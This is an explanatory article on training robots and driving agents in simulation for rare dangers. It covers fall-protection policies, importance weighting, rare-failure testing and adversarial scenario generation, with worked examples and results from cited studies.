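# Training agents on simulated rare and dangerous situations: what carries over to the real world and what does not

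## What it means to rehearse a danger in simulation

Engineers often use simulation to train robots, self-driving cars and other machines for emergencies that are too rare or too dangerous to practise for real. A computer program calculates what would happen in the emergency, the machine's control software acts in the simulation many thousands of times, and a training procedure strengthens whatever worked. The engineers then put the trained software on the real machine. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports that nearly all modern research on robot locomotion starts with training in a simulator and moves to hardware afterwards. But every simulator gets some things wrong, and the rarer a danger is, the less real data there is for finding those errors.

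A full-size humanoid robot weighs between 30 and 80 kg, and one uncontrolled fall can ruin its sensors and motors, so researchers want to avoid training it with real falls. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead used a simulated copy of the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. It started with a controller that could already walk and disrupted it in six ways that had caused trouble on real hardware: noisy sensors, shoves to the torso, a slipping foot, obstacles up to 15 cm high, delays of up to 200 milliseconds, and a body whose physical properties differed from what the controller expected. Each run combined one to three of these, and the runs produced 81,920 recorded sequences of a robot losing its balance.

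They trained a small neural network on the recordings to recognise when a fall has become unavoidable. In one of its better configurations, it gave about 0.4 seconds of warning before impact and raised a false alarm in 0.06% of stable states. A second network then controls the body to limit damage on landing. It learned some manoeuvres that nobody had scripted, such as pulling in the legs so that the lower body lands first, or rotating the waist by 180 degrees, which no human can do.

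In more than 5,000 simulated falls, Meng and colleagues found that peak contact force was 68.3% lower, and peak joint torque 78.4% lower, than for a robot that kept trying to walk. On the physical robot they measured impulse (force added up over time) and found it 22.1% lower than for a robot whose motors only damped the motion. These results can't be compared directly to judge how much of the benefit carried over, because the physical test used a different measure and a tougher baseline. The closest simulated comparison, impulse against the same damping baseline, shows a reduction of about 18%, though over a single simulation step rather than the 100 milliseconds measured on the robot. The modest reduction in impulse therefore seems to have carried over, but the larger reductions in peak force and torque have not been checked on hardware.

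### The basic vocabulary

An *agent* is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Here, the agent is the robot and its control software. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is usually a neural network. The SafeFall policy receives the robot's orientation, its joint angles and speeds, and the policy's own recent actions, and 50 times a second it outputs target positions for 29 joints.

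*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error, using a numerical score called the reward. In the standard formulation, given in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive moments and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Nobody tells the agent how to earn a high total, so training tries variations and shifts the policy towards those that scored better.

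The result therefore depends heavily on the reward, since the agent's designers get only what they manage to express in numbers. To protect the expensive parts, Meng and colleagues penalised contact forces on the head and hands with a weight of 1,000, against 1 for the shins and shoulders and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Lyu and Wang, 2025) describes an early reward that failed. It directly rewarded a simulated humanoid for bracing with its arms, and the humanoid learned to ram them straight into the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. When the reward was changed to penalise impacts and overloaded joints across the whole body, the humanoid instead learned to fold its arms into a triangle that spread the load.

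A *simulator* is any program that computes what happens after an action. It has to approximate how the world responds and what the agent's sensors then report. Engineers can write one from the laws of physics, as in SafeFall. They can also train a neural network on recordings of the real world to predict what comes next, either as video or as a compressed list of numbers. A simulator learned this way is called a *world model*. Many simulators combine the two methods. In *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter (2019) used physics to simulate the body of their four-legged robot ANYmal, but they simulated its motors with a network trained on real measurements because the motors' springs and gears are hard to describe in equations.

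A *rollout* is one simulated sequence of situations and actions, such as a robot being shoved, staggering, falling and hitting the ground. Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of rollouts. Bao and colleagues estimate that learning a stable walking gait takes tens of millions of interactions, which would require months of continuous running on a physical robot, with someone present to pick it up when it falls. Even then, the robot would rarely encounter the disturbances that matter most for safety. Shi and colleagues ran thousands of simulated humanoids in parallel and chose which disturbances the robots faced.

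### Training, testing and deciding

In most of the work on rare dangers, *rehearsal* means training in a simulator. The policy changes with each batch of rollouts, and once training ends the robot no longer needs the simulator.

A simulator can also test a finished policy, which engineers keep fixed while they measure its performance. Shi and colleagues built a benchmark of 162 such test situations. In some, a standing or walking robot was pushed on the head, torso or pelvis from eight directions, with forces of up to 750 newtons. In others, one motor in its left leg was disabled mid-stride. The tests were *closed-loop*, meaning that the robot's actions changed what happened next. An ordinary walking controller that had never been trained for falls caused higher contact forces than simply holding the robot's default pose.

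Engineers can repeat simulated tests exactly, which Aljalbout and colleagues consider impossible with physical robots. But a test in the training simulator shares that simulator's errors, so a policy that exploits an error in the physics during training will exploit it again during the test. Testing the policy in a second simulator partly solves this problem. Shi and colleagues also examined their policy's falls in MuJoCo, a physics engine they considered more accurate than the one they had trained in.

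The remaining use of a simulator is to help an agent choose actions during live operation. The agent can simulate several candidate actions, compare the predicted results, carry out the most promising one, and repeat the process from its new state. A chess program does this with the rules of chess as its simulator. This method takes time, and a humanoid robot that will hit the floor in 0.4 seconds has very little, which is a good reason to train the reaction beforehand and keep it in a fast network. World models can serve any of these purposes, but the best-known systems built around them, Dyna from the early 1990s and its modern relative Dreamer, use the learned model mainly for training.

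Rehearsal is offline in the everyday sense that it takes place away from live operation. This is sometimes confused with *offline reinforcement learning*, a narrower technique in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and never tries anything new, in a simulator or anywhere else. SafeFall uses a fixed set of recordings but is not offline in this narrower sense. In the later stage of training, its landing policy starts from a recorded moment of lost balance, then chooses its own movements while the simulator computes the consequences. An offline learner given the same recordings would have to estimate the value of an unrecorded movement from the recorded ones.

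### Threat simulation in dreams

People may also rehearse dangers offline, in their dreams. In *The reinterpretation of dreams*, Revonsuo (2000) proposed threat simulation theory, which holds that the biological function of dreaming is to simulate threatening events and rehearse recognising and avoiding them. Ancestral humans led short, dangerous lives, so any advantage in dealing with danger would have helped them survive and reproduce. A brain that replayed dangerous experiences in varied combinations would have provided practice without the risk. The theory makes the strong claim that this practice should improve a person's ability to avoid threats even if they never remember the dream.

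Most tests of the theory have measured what people dream, not what they can do afterwards. Revonsuo and Valli (2000), in *Dreaming and consciousness*, rated 592 dreams from 52 people and reported that threats were more frequent and more severe than in waking life, and that the dreamer, usually the target, tended to react with a sensible defence. Valli (2008), in *Threat Simulation*, brought together similar ratings for Finnish and Swedish students and for Palestinian and Kurdish children, some of them traumatised, and concluded that real threats do shape dream content. She left the question of whether the rehearsal improves performance to future tests. Dream content can't answer it, because people would also have threatening dreams after threatening experiences if dreams just reflected waking life. *Constructive episodic simulation in dreams* describes a rival account by the psychologist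 G. William Domhoff, in which dreams simulate waking experience but are not claimed to prepare the dreamer for the future.

In *Dream content and slow waves benefit prey against predator in a video game confrontation* (Brandão, Scott and colleagues, 2026), pairs of volunteers played a shooting game in which a "predator" with a shotgun hunted an unarmed "prey", then napped, reported any dreams and played again. Among the ten prey players who dreamed, those whose dreams had more to do with the game gained more points in the second round (a rank correlation of 0.86). Among the six predators who dreamed, there was no significant relation. This is weak support for the idea that rehearsing a threat in dreams improves performance, because the experiment had no comparison group that stayed awake and the prey players as a group did not significantly raise their overall score. Dreaming specifically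 of being prey, the closest thing to rehearsing the threat, also did not correlate significantly with the gains.

The main objection to the theory, which Brandão and colleagues also report, is that few dreams contain a realistic threat and that dreamers who meet one seldom deal with it successfully. Defenders reply that modern life is too safe to activate the mechanism. *Dreaming during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes the overall evidence as mixed, which seems fair. This evidence doesn't prove anything about machines, but it does motivate the question of what carries over from simulation. Practice against an unrealistic threat could plausibly help, do nothing or teach the wrong reflex, and counting how often threats appear doesn't show which.

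### The three questions for any rehearsal

For machines researchers can measure the waking response directly, and there are three things to find out.

Rehearsing a danger in simulation usually improves the response there, since that is what the training optimises, but the result can depend on the measure. The policy of Shi and colleagues had the lowest contact forces and motion energy in their benchmark, yet it drove the robot's joints into their end stops slightly harder than holding the default pose did.

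A simulated environment always differs from the real one (the reality gap), and the agent's results may differ too (the performance gap). Only trials on the real machine can show whether an improvement made in simulation carries over. Lee and colleagues trained the robot ANYmal to get up after a fall entirely in simulation, then used the policy on the physical robot without further training, which is called *zero-shot transfer*. The robot fell more than 100 times in their experiments and failed to get up three times.

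*Does the training extend to dangers that the agent did not rehearse?* ANYmal's self-righting failures occurred when a leg joint had wound through a full turn or more, a position that its policy had hardly ever met in training. Lee and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a fall from walking and easy to correct. They are probably right, but only real falls revealed the problem. They also expect their controller to fail on steep or rough ground, because they trained and tested it only on flat ground. SafeFall's landing policy did carry over to an unfamiliar style of walking without retraining, with peak contact forces half those of the damping baseline, but the network that predicts falls had to be retrained. The real trials included a misstep off a 30 cm platform, but Meng and colleagues still describe the system as reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, and they note that falls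 often do the most damage on stairs and ledges.

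## Why rare dangers are practised more often than they occur, and what that does to the agent

Anyone who sets up a rehearsal has to decide how often the agent will face the danger. If a rare danger appears only at its *base rate*, which is how often it occurs in real operation, nearly all of the training is wasted, and the agent may never face the danger at all.

Suppose a dangerous event has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in each episode, where an episode is one complete run, such as a single car trip. If an engineer simulates 100,000 episodes, the event will happen once on average, but the chance that it never happens is 0.99999^100,000, or about 37%. Even with 200,000 episodes, that chance is about 14%. In general, if an event has probability p per episode, the chance of not seeing it in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small.

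The same formula shows that a clean record proves little. An agent with a fairly high true failure rate p could, by luck, get through n test episodes without failing. The chance of this falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. After 100,000 clean episodes, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 100,000.

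In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it causes an accident less than once per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the company would need 300 million miles without an at-fault accident to show this with 95% confidence.

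Rarity also weakens training, because a batch of rollouts without the danger contains no information about how to handle it. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet and André, 2021) studied an agent that had to choose a partner for cooperation when most candidates weren't interested. Methods that improve a policy by following a gradient (an estimate of which small changes would raise the score) struggled when willing partners were rare. Rarity did not affect an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by their scores. But most work on robots and cars uses gradient methods, where the usual remedy is to make the simulator produce the danger more often.

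### Correcting for the extra practice

More practice distorts every average that the engineer takes over the simulated episodes, but there is an exact correction. Let p(x) be the real probability of situation x, q(x) the probability of practising it, and c(x) the cost of what the agent does in it. The real expected cost is the sum of p(x)c(x) over all situations. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

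Σ p(x) c(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · c(x).

The right-hand side multiplies each cost by p(x)/q(x), the *importance weight*, and averages the results over practice episodes. This method is called *importance sampling*. It gives the correct answer on average for any q that is above zero wherever a real situation could produce a cost.

If 10% of practice episodes contain the 1-in-100,000 event, each dangerous episode gets a weight of 0.0001 and each harmless one a weight of about 1.11. A run of 100,000 episodes then includes about 10,000 dangerous ones, which together count as much as the one expected in 100,000 real episodes. The danger has the correct influence on the average, but the estimate of its harm rests on 10,000 examples instead of one or none.

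The estimate becomes unstable when engineers practise something much less often than it occurs. Suppose the car can also meet black ice, again with a real probability of 1 in 100,000, but the scenario generator concentrates on pedestrians and produces ice only once in 100 million episodes. Each icy episode then has a weight of 1,000. In a run of a million episodes, there is a 99% chance that no ice appears, so the estimate leaves it out. If one icy episode does appear, the estimated frequency of ice is 100 times too high. The average over many runs would be right, but an engineer usually has only one. The instability comes from a term in the estimate's variance, p(x)²c(x)²/q(x), which grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero.

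Long episodes make the variance worse, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. If each step's weight averages 1 with a variance of only 0.05, the product over 100 independent steps has a variance of about 130. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) addresses high variance with multiple importance sampling, which draws episodes from several practice distributions so that one can cover situations that another rarely samples.

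### Finding the failures that random tests miss

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested a simulated racing car on randomly generated tracks and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from random starting poses. In the median case, the trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, which is more episodes than the humanoid was trained on. An engineer who ran a normal number of tests would probably conclude that it never fell.

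The researchers wanted a network that could predict from the starting conditions which episodes would end in failure, so that they could run only the episodes it flagged. Training such a network takes many examples of failure, and a good agent rarely fails, so they used records of the same agent from earlier in its training, when it failed far more often. This works if the early and late versions fail in related ways. The predicted probabilities of failure can be much too high and still be useful, as long as they rank the starting conditions roughly correctly.

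For each test, the search drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses and ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, it found a driving crash after about 5 episodes, compared with about 1,000 for random testing, and a humanoid fall after 33 episodes, compared with 110,000. Across five agents in each setting, the median reduction in episodes was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. Measured in time, including the time to train the predictor, the reductions were 27-fold and 61-fold.

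A simpler method, replaying the starting poses that had caused falls during training, also beat random testing in most cases. But one humanoid had learned to cope with all of those poses and still fell from others, so replay found none of its failures.

Uesato and colleagues used importance weights to estimate how often the agent fails. They showed that the estimate is least noisy when each starting condition is practised in proportion to its real probability times the square root of its failure probability. If two poses are equally common in reality but one is four times as likely to cause a fall, that one should be practised twice as often. Getting within a factor of three of the true failure rate, with 95% confidence, took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These savings are smaller than those from searching for a single failure,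 because an estimate has to cover every way of failing, not just the first one found.

The main weakness is that the predictor can overlook a kind of failure that the earlier agents never showed. The test would then rarely sample that failure and would usually underestimate the risk. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. This protects against doing worse than random testing, but both methods can still miss the same failure.

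The experiments also give a reason not to trust the last policy from training. Among 50 versions of the humanoid's policy saved during training, later ones were not reliably safer, probably because falls had become too rare to guide the training. Random testing recorded no failures for 36 of the 50, so it gave no basis for choosing between them. The predictor-guided test picked a version that failed less than a third as often.

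### Dropping the uneventful steps

Starting conditions are convenient to vary, but many road accidents depend on what other drivers do halfway through a trip. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) treated the environment as an adversary and trained it towards the events that matter most for the estimate. The best-known version of this idea is dense reinforcement learning, which Feng, Sun and colleagues presented in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They trained the background vehicles, while the self-driving car under test learned nothing.

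In ordinary traffic, nothing a background vehicle could do in the next tenth of a second would change the chance of a crash, so these moments add only noise to its training. Feng and colleagues identified them by measuring how likely a crash was within about a second, removed them, and treated the remaining moments as consecutive. They proved that if the removed moments truly have no effect on the outcome, the training gradient stays correct on average and its variance doesn't increase. Under a further assumption, which they consider valid early in training, the variance falls at least in proportion to the share of moments kept, so keeping a tenth of them would cut it to a tenth or less.

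In a comparison of the two kinds of training, a network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the self-driving car and earned a reward for making it crash. Dense training discarded 99.3% of the time steps, including every step of 80.5% of the episodes. The network trained this way learned to cause crashes, while the same algorithm trained on all the data made no progress.

Causing crashes doesn't show how often they would happen naturally, so the full test environment limited hostile driving. The background vehicles followed behaviour modelled on recordings of real traffic, except at critical moments, when one vehicle could make a hostile manoeuvre with a probability the network had learned. This limit also keeps the weights from becoming extreme, because each stretch of natural behaviour multiplies the weight by 1.

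On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 3.2 of every 1,000 episodes, around 20,000 times the rate in natural traffic. After weighting to correct for this, the rates for the different types of crash agreed with those from natural traffic, within the precision of the experiment. Reaching a set precision took about 91,000 episodes instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer.

The result depended on how Feng and colleagues collected the training data. When they used the network's own current behaviour to generate the data, the finished environment underestimated the crash rate. If the network never made a certain manoeuvre, the data couldn't include the crash that would follow, and training could even push the network away from crashes that are hard to estimate. They solved this by collecting data with a fixed rule that made hostile manoeuvres 1% of the time.

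They then put a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan, surrounded by virtual traffic. They needed about 156 test runs on the highway track and 117 on the urban track to estimate its crash rates to within 30%. They calculated that the same estimates would have taken 25 million and 21 million runs in natural traffic. To keep the number of runs manageable, they had replaced detailed models of human drivers with simpler ones. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the trials tested its planning but not its ability to see other cars. The method's efficiency seems well established, but I would not read the crash rates as estimates for public roads.

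*Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), an announcement from Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, presents these rare manoeuvres as something self-driving cars need for better training. The paper it announces leaves training the car to future study.

### Learning with the weights

Importance weights can correct training as well as testing. *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) took a step in this direction with a simulated telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once every four years, and the network had no spare routes, so any failure cut off traffic and incurred a large penalty. The algorithm adjusted the simulated failure rate during training so as to practise failures in proportion to their share of the total expected reward or penalty. The rate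 settled at one failure per link every 54 days, about 27 times the real rate. The algorithm's estimate of the network's long-term value converged quickly, while the standard method, practising at the real rate, took much longer to reach the same value.

The algorithm only evaluated a fixed policy. *FIRE* (2022) uses the same weights to learn a policy for moving computing services between servers and placing backups in case a server fails. Frank and colleagues also assumed that the engineer knows the true probability of the event and that the agent's actions don't affect it. These assumptions may hold for a cable failure, but a skid depends partly on how fast the car was going.

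An engineer may not know in advance which events matter. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) gives the example of a helicopter flying in varying winds, a few of which could make it crash. The method alternates between improving the policy, using weighted rollouts, and changing the distribution of simulated winds to make the policy's gradient less noisy. The second update tends to favour the rare winds that have large effects on the score. To compute the weights, the simulator still has to supply the ratio of each wind's real probability to its probability in practice.

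Rare events cause a further difficulty because some of the policy's parameters may matter only during a crash, when the rewards are on a completely different scale. Ciosek and Whiteson therefore gave each parameter its own step size. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the method converges to a locally optimal policy, and that a poor practice distribution slows convergence but does not prevent it. The method learned better and faster than ordinary training in tests on a simulated robot arm and on variants of a standard toy problem in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley.

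The goal is still the best average result at real-world base rates, unlike in methods that prepare the agent for the worst case.

### What happens without the weights

Many simulated training programmes omit the importance weights that would correct for practising dangers more often than they occur. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) describes replayed traffic, graded curricula and adversarial training as using the same basic form of learning and differing mainly in the distribution of practice scenarios. A policy trained without these weights is suited to its simulation, where danger may be thousands of times more common than on the road.

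In a simplified example, a car can either brake or continue. A cue, such as a movement beside a parked van, appears in 90% of dangerous episodes and 1% of harmless ones. The penalty is 1 for braking needlessly and 1,000 for a collision. Braking always prevents the collision and carries no penalty when the danger is real.

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a million episodes include 10 dangerous ones, and the cue appears in 9 of them. It also appears in about 10,000 harmless episodes, so the probability of danger given the cue is only about 0.0009. Continuing has an expected loss of about 0.9, which is slightly lower than the expected loss of almost 1 for braking.

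Now suppose 10% of the training episodes are dangerous and the episodes are not weighted. The probability of danger given the cue rises to 91%, and the expected loss from continuing is 909, so the agent learns to brake at every cue. It also learns to brake without a cue, because 1.1% of the training episodes without one are dangerous, making the expected loss from continuing 11. The totals for a million episodes are as follows.

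| Policy | Cost at the real base rate | Cost in unweighted practice |
|---|---|---|
| Never brake | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Brake only at the cue | 11,000 | 10,009,000 |
| Always brake | 999,990 | 900,000 |

The policy that scores best in practice episodes would incur about 100 times the penalty of never braking in the real world. Weighting each dangerous practice episode by 0.0001 and each harmless one by 1.11 would rank the policies as they rank in reality. Reducing the share of dangerous episodes to 0.1% would also help, because the agent would then brake only when the cue appears.

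The best policy depends on the penalty for a collision. Above about 1,111, the car should brake at the cue even at the real base rate. At 10,000 braking is clearly right, because continuing has an expected penalty of 9. Above about 990,000 the car should brake in every episode, which amounts to not driving. Practising the danger in 10% of episodes without weights affects the agent's choices as much as multiplying the collision penalty by about 11,000. Engineers who want a more cautious car can instead raise the penalty openly, so that they know what value they have set.

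The weights are only as accurate as the base rate used to calculate them. In this example, a true rate of 1.2 in 100,000 instead of 1 would make braking at the cue the better choice. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below the break-even point of 1.11 in 100,000 would take about 270,000 real episodes without the danger. An error this close to the break-even point does little harm, but for many dangers engineers don't know the base rate to within a factor of ten.

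Oversampling dangerous situations does much less harm when the agent can clearly tell them from safe ones. SafeFall's landing policy can train only on falls because the fall predictor decides when to activate it. The risk of overreacting then comes from the predictor, so the key measure is its false-alarm rate during normal walking.

### Signs of overcaution in driving research

Driving researchers raise this concern more often than they measure it. *Lamarck's Driving School* warns that a focus on dangerous scenarios "may bias training toward worst-case scenarios", but presents this as a possibility, not an experimental result. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, object that adversarial training usually fails to reflect how rare critical risks are. They give their adversary a limited budget for interference, which it has to save for critical moments, and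 train the driving agent to balance safety against efficiency.

There is some evidence that extra practice on hard cases can simply help. Uesato and colleagues trained their racing car on tracks with sharper bends than those in the test, which cut its failure rate about 20-fold. The car can detect how sharp a bend is, so learning to handle sharp bends need not change how it takes gentle ones. Uesato and colleagues didn't report whether the car also became slower.

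*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) deals with a less visible danger, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked truck in the driving simulator CARLA. During training, an expert controller takes over when the risk rises, and the agent learns from these interventions. The car drove conservatively early in training and more confidently later, so practising a hidden hazard need not make an agent permanently timid. A stricter test would measure how the car drives past the many parked trucks with nobody behind them.

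Forgetting is the clearest measured harm from further training. *MindDrive* (2025) trains a driving model by trial and error in simulation, and continuing past the best number of training rounds reduced its success rate from 55.09% to 45.12%. The paper attributes this to the model overfitting recent experience and losing earlier skills. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports losses of 3.1 to 7.3 points on a composite driving score after continual fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, which trains small added adapters on hard cases, avoided the loss and gained 41 points on those cases.

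Forgetting and overcaution can both lower a car's overall score, but they need different remedies. Importance weights would correct a car that brakes too often because it has practised too many emergencies, but would do little for one that has forgotten how to follow a lane. Telling the two apart requires counting how often the car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic, with dangers occurring at their real-world rate.

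## How dangerous scenarios are produced

Engineers can write some dangerous scenarios by hand, but an agent can learn to pass a small fixed set without becoming safer in other situations. Most recent methods therefore generate scenarios automatically, usually by searching for situations in which the agent fails.

A search for dangerous scenarios can produce one that no policy could survive, such as a car boxed in by several others that all close in at once. Reinforcement learning compares outcomes, so if every action ends in the same crash with the same penalty, the policy can't learn from that episode which action is better. Driving simulators often give one fixed penalty for any collision. A policy can still learn from an unavoidable accident if the reward measures how bad it was. SafeFall's landing policy, for example, learns from unavoidable falls because some landings hit harder than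 others.

The search can also produce a scenario that no real road user would cause, and the agent then learns the wrong defence. If simulated cars keep swerving across two lanes to hit it, the agent may learn to stay far back from all traffic. A generator rewarded only for crashes tends to produce these unrealistic scenarios, as well as impossible ones, because they are the easiest way to make a good driver crash.

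### Editing recorded traffic

One way to keep a dangerous scenario realistic is to start with a recording in which nothing went wrong and change it until the car crashes. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) does this with a system called STRIVE. It takes 8-second clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, keeps the first 2 seconds of each clip and rewrites the other 6.

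To measure realism, Rempe and colleagues trained a neural network on the recordings to predict how all the vehicles in a scene move together. The network represents each vehicle's future as a short list of numbers, which it converts into a path that a vehicle could physically drive. It also estimates how probable each list is, given the road and the preceding traffic. STRIVE adjusts the numbers step by step to make another vehicle collide with the car under test. It penalizes improbable driving, straying from the recording, leaving the road and hitting other traffic.

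Rempe and colleagues reduced the penalty for improbable driving almost to zero for the attacker, the vehicle closest to causing the crash. The recordings contain no collisions, so at full strength the penalty made it hard for any vehicle to hit the car. The attacker still has to move like a vehicle, but its decisions, which matter most, are the least constrained in the scene. Even so, STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard as those of a simpler method that steered one chosen vehicle without the traffic model, and they left the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5%).

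STRIVE then holds the other vehicles to their new paths and searches for a path that would have taken the car through safely. If it finds none, it discards the scenario. When a simple rule-based program drove the car, 27.4% of the edited clips ended in a collision, compared with 1.2% before editing. STRIVE found a safe path for 86.8% of those collisions, and collisions from behind were the least likely to have one. The check can keep scenarios that a real driver could not escape, because the search knows where every vehicle will be for the whole clip, while a real driver has to react as the danger develops.

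Rempe and colleagues used the surviving scenarios to tune the program's settings, such as its maximum speed and acceleration, and tested it on held-out clips. When tuned on ordinary traffic alone, the program crashed in 68.6% of the generated scenarios and 4.6% of the ordinary ones. Adding generated scenarios to the tuning cut crashes in generated scenarios to 51.4% but raised them in ordinary traffic to 6.0%. The remaining collisions in generated scenarios also happened at higher speed, 13.9 metres per second instead of 10.5. Rempe and colleagues report that the retuned program drove too aggressively in ordinary traffic, presumably because speeding up is one way to escape an approaching car.

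They solved this by giving the program separate settings for emergencies and training a small network to decide when to use them, much as SafeFall's fall predictor activates its landing policy. The crash rate returned to 4.6% in ordinary traffic and was 54.3% in generated scenarios. Many of the remaining crashes happened because the program could not change lanes. A better driver could have avoided them, but this program could not with any settings, so the remedy was to redesign it.

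### Training an opponent

STRIVE attacks a finished program, but an opponent can also learn alongside the agent, as Pinto and colleagues proposed for robots in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They argued that errors in a simulator, such as the wrong friction or mass, act like extra forces on the robot. An agent that can withstand the forces an opponent chooses should therefore also withstand many simulator errors.

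The adversary is a second policy that applies the forces, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Training looks for

max over π, min over ν, of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the agent's policy, ν is the adversary's, and each reward depends on what both of them do. In practice, the engineer trains the agent for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary against a frozen agent, and repeats.

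*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) writes the same kind of objective for a single situation s:

V*(s) = max over π, min over o, of Σₐ π(a|s) [R(s, a, o) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a, o) V*(s′)].

Here a is the agent's action, o is the adversary's, R is the immediate reward, and P is the probability of reaching the next situation s′. The value of a situation is the highest total reward the agent can secure if the adversary chooses the most harmful action now and at every later step. Base rates don't appear in the equation, so importance weights have nothing to correct. The agent prepares for the worst disturbance the adversary can produce, however rare it would be in reality.

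Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five standard simulated bodies, from a balancing pendulum to a two-legged walker. They reported better results than with ordinary training, both when the test conditions differed from the training conditions and when no adversary was present. All of these gains were measured in simulation.

The adversary and the agent are hard to keep in balance. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can learn faster than the agent, which leads to excessive disturbances and unstable training. If the adversary can always knock the robot over, the agent again faces a scenario that no policy could survive. Some researchers have added stability conditions from control theory, which need extra tuning and computation. Others let the adversary alter only the agent's own actions. This limits the adversary's influence, but it works better for errors in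 the actions than for lasting changes in the physics.

In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer tested finished driving policies by training a new adversary against each one to disturb its steering and acceleration. This is a demanding test because the policy has not trained against that adversary. As the new adversary grew stronger, policies trained with Pinto and colleagues' method earned about as little reward as a policy trained with no adversary. Failures were less common with a policy trained in a game where the adversary's reward was not simply the negative of the agent's.

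In *MAGICS*, Wang and Hu (2024) trained a robot's policy in simulation against a learned adversary that applied forces of up to 50 newtons, then tested it on a physical robot while a person tugged on it. The robot withstood varying pulls from different angles, while a baseline policy trained with the same force limit failed under weaker ones. The demonstration was small, but it tested the policy against forces that did not come from the adversary used in training.

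### Opponents that keep up with the driver

Engineers can limit a disturbing force in newtons. Limiting a hostile driver is harder, because the limit has to describe what people do on the road. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, presented a method called closed-loop adversarial training. Its objective is again a maximum over policies of a minimum over traffic, but the minimum covers only realistic traffic. They took 500 scenes of 9 seconds each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, and ran them in the simulator MetaDrive. Each training episode goes as follows:

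1. Pick a recorded scene at random and keep its first second.
2. Use a motion-prediction network to propose 32 paths that one chosen vehicle could take over the next 8 seconds, each with a probability.
3. Look up the agent's last five drives through the same scene.
4. Score each proposed path by its probability and by how likely it is to hit one of those drives, counting later collisions for slightly less because the predictions become less certain.
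5. Replay the scene with the highest-scoring path, let the agent drive through it, and update the policy.
6. Store the new drive for the next time this scene comes up.

If a proposed path has probability p and would hit the agent at time step k of a drive with probability q, that drive adds p × q × 0.99ᵏ to the path's score. A swerve that people almost never make has a small p, so the system chooses it only if no likelier path would cause a crash. The attacks change as the agent improves because the system aims them at the agent's recent drives. Generating each attack took about 3 seconds, compared with about 150 for STRIVE, which matters over thousands of training episodes.

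Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on 400 of the scenes. They tested it on the other 100, both as recorded and with attacks generated against the trained policy.

| Traffic used in training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed, recorded traffic | Crashes, generated attacks | Route completed, generated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
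| Attacks generated once, before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

Training with CAT reduced crashes in held-out scenes of both kinds, and the agent completed almost as much of its route in recorded traffic as before. Training on rule-based attacks, which overwrote other vehicles' paths without a model of human driving, also reduced crashes, but the agent then completed 10 percentage points less of its route in recorded traffic. This drop, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overly conservative driving, is one of the few direct measurements of an agent learning the wrong defence.

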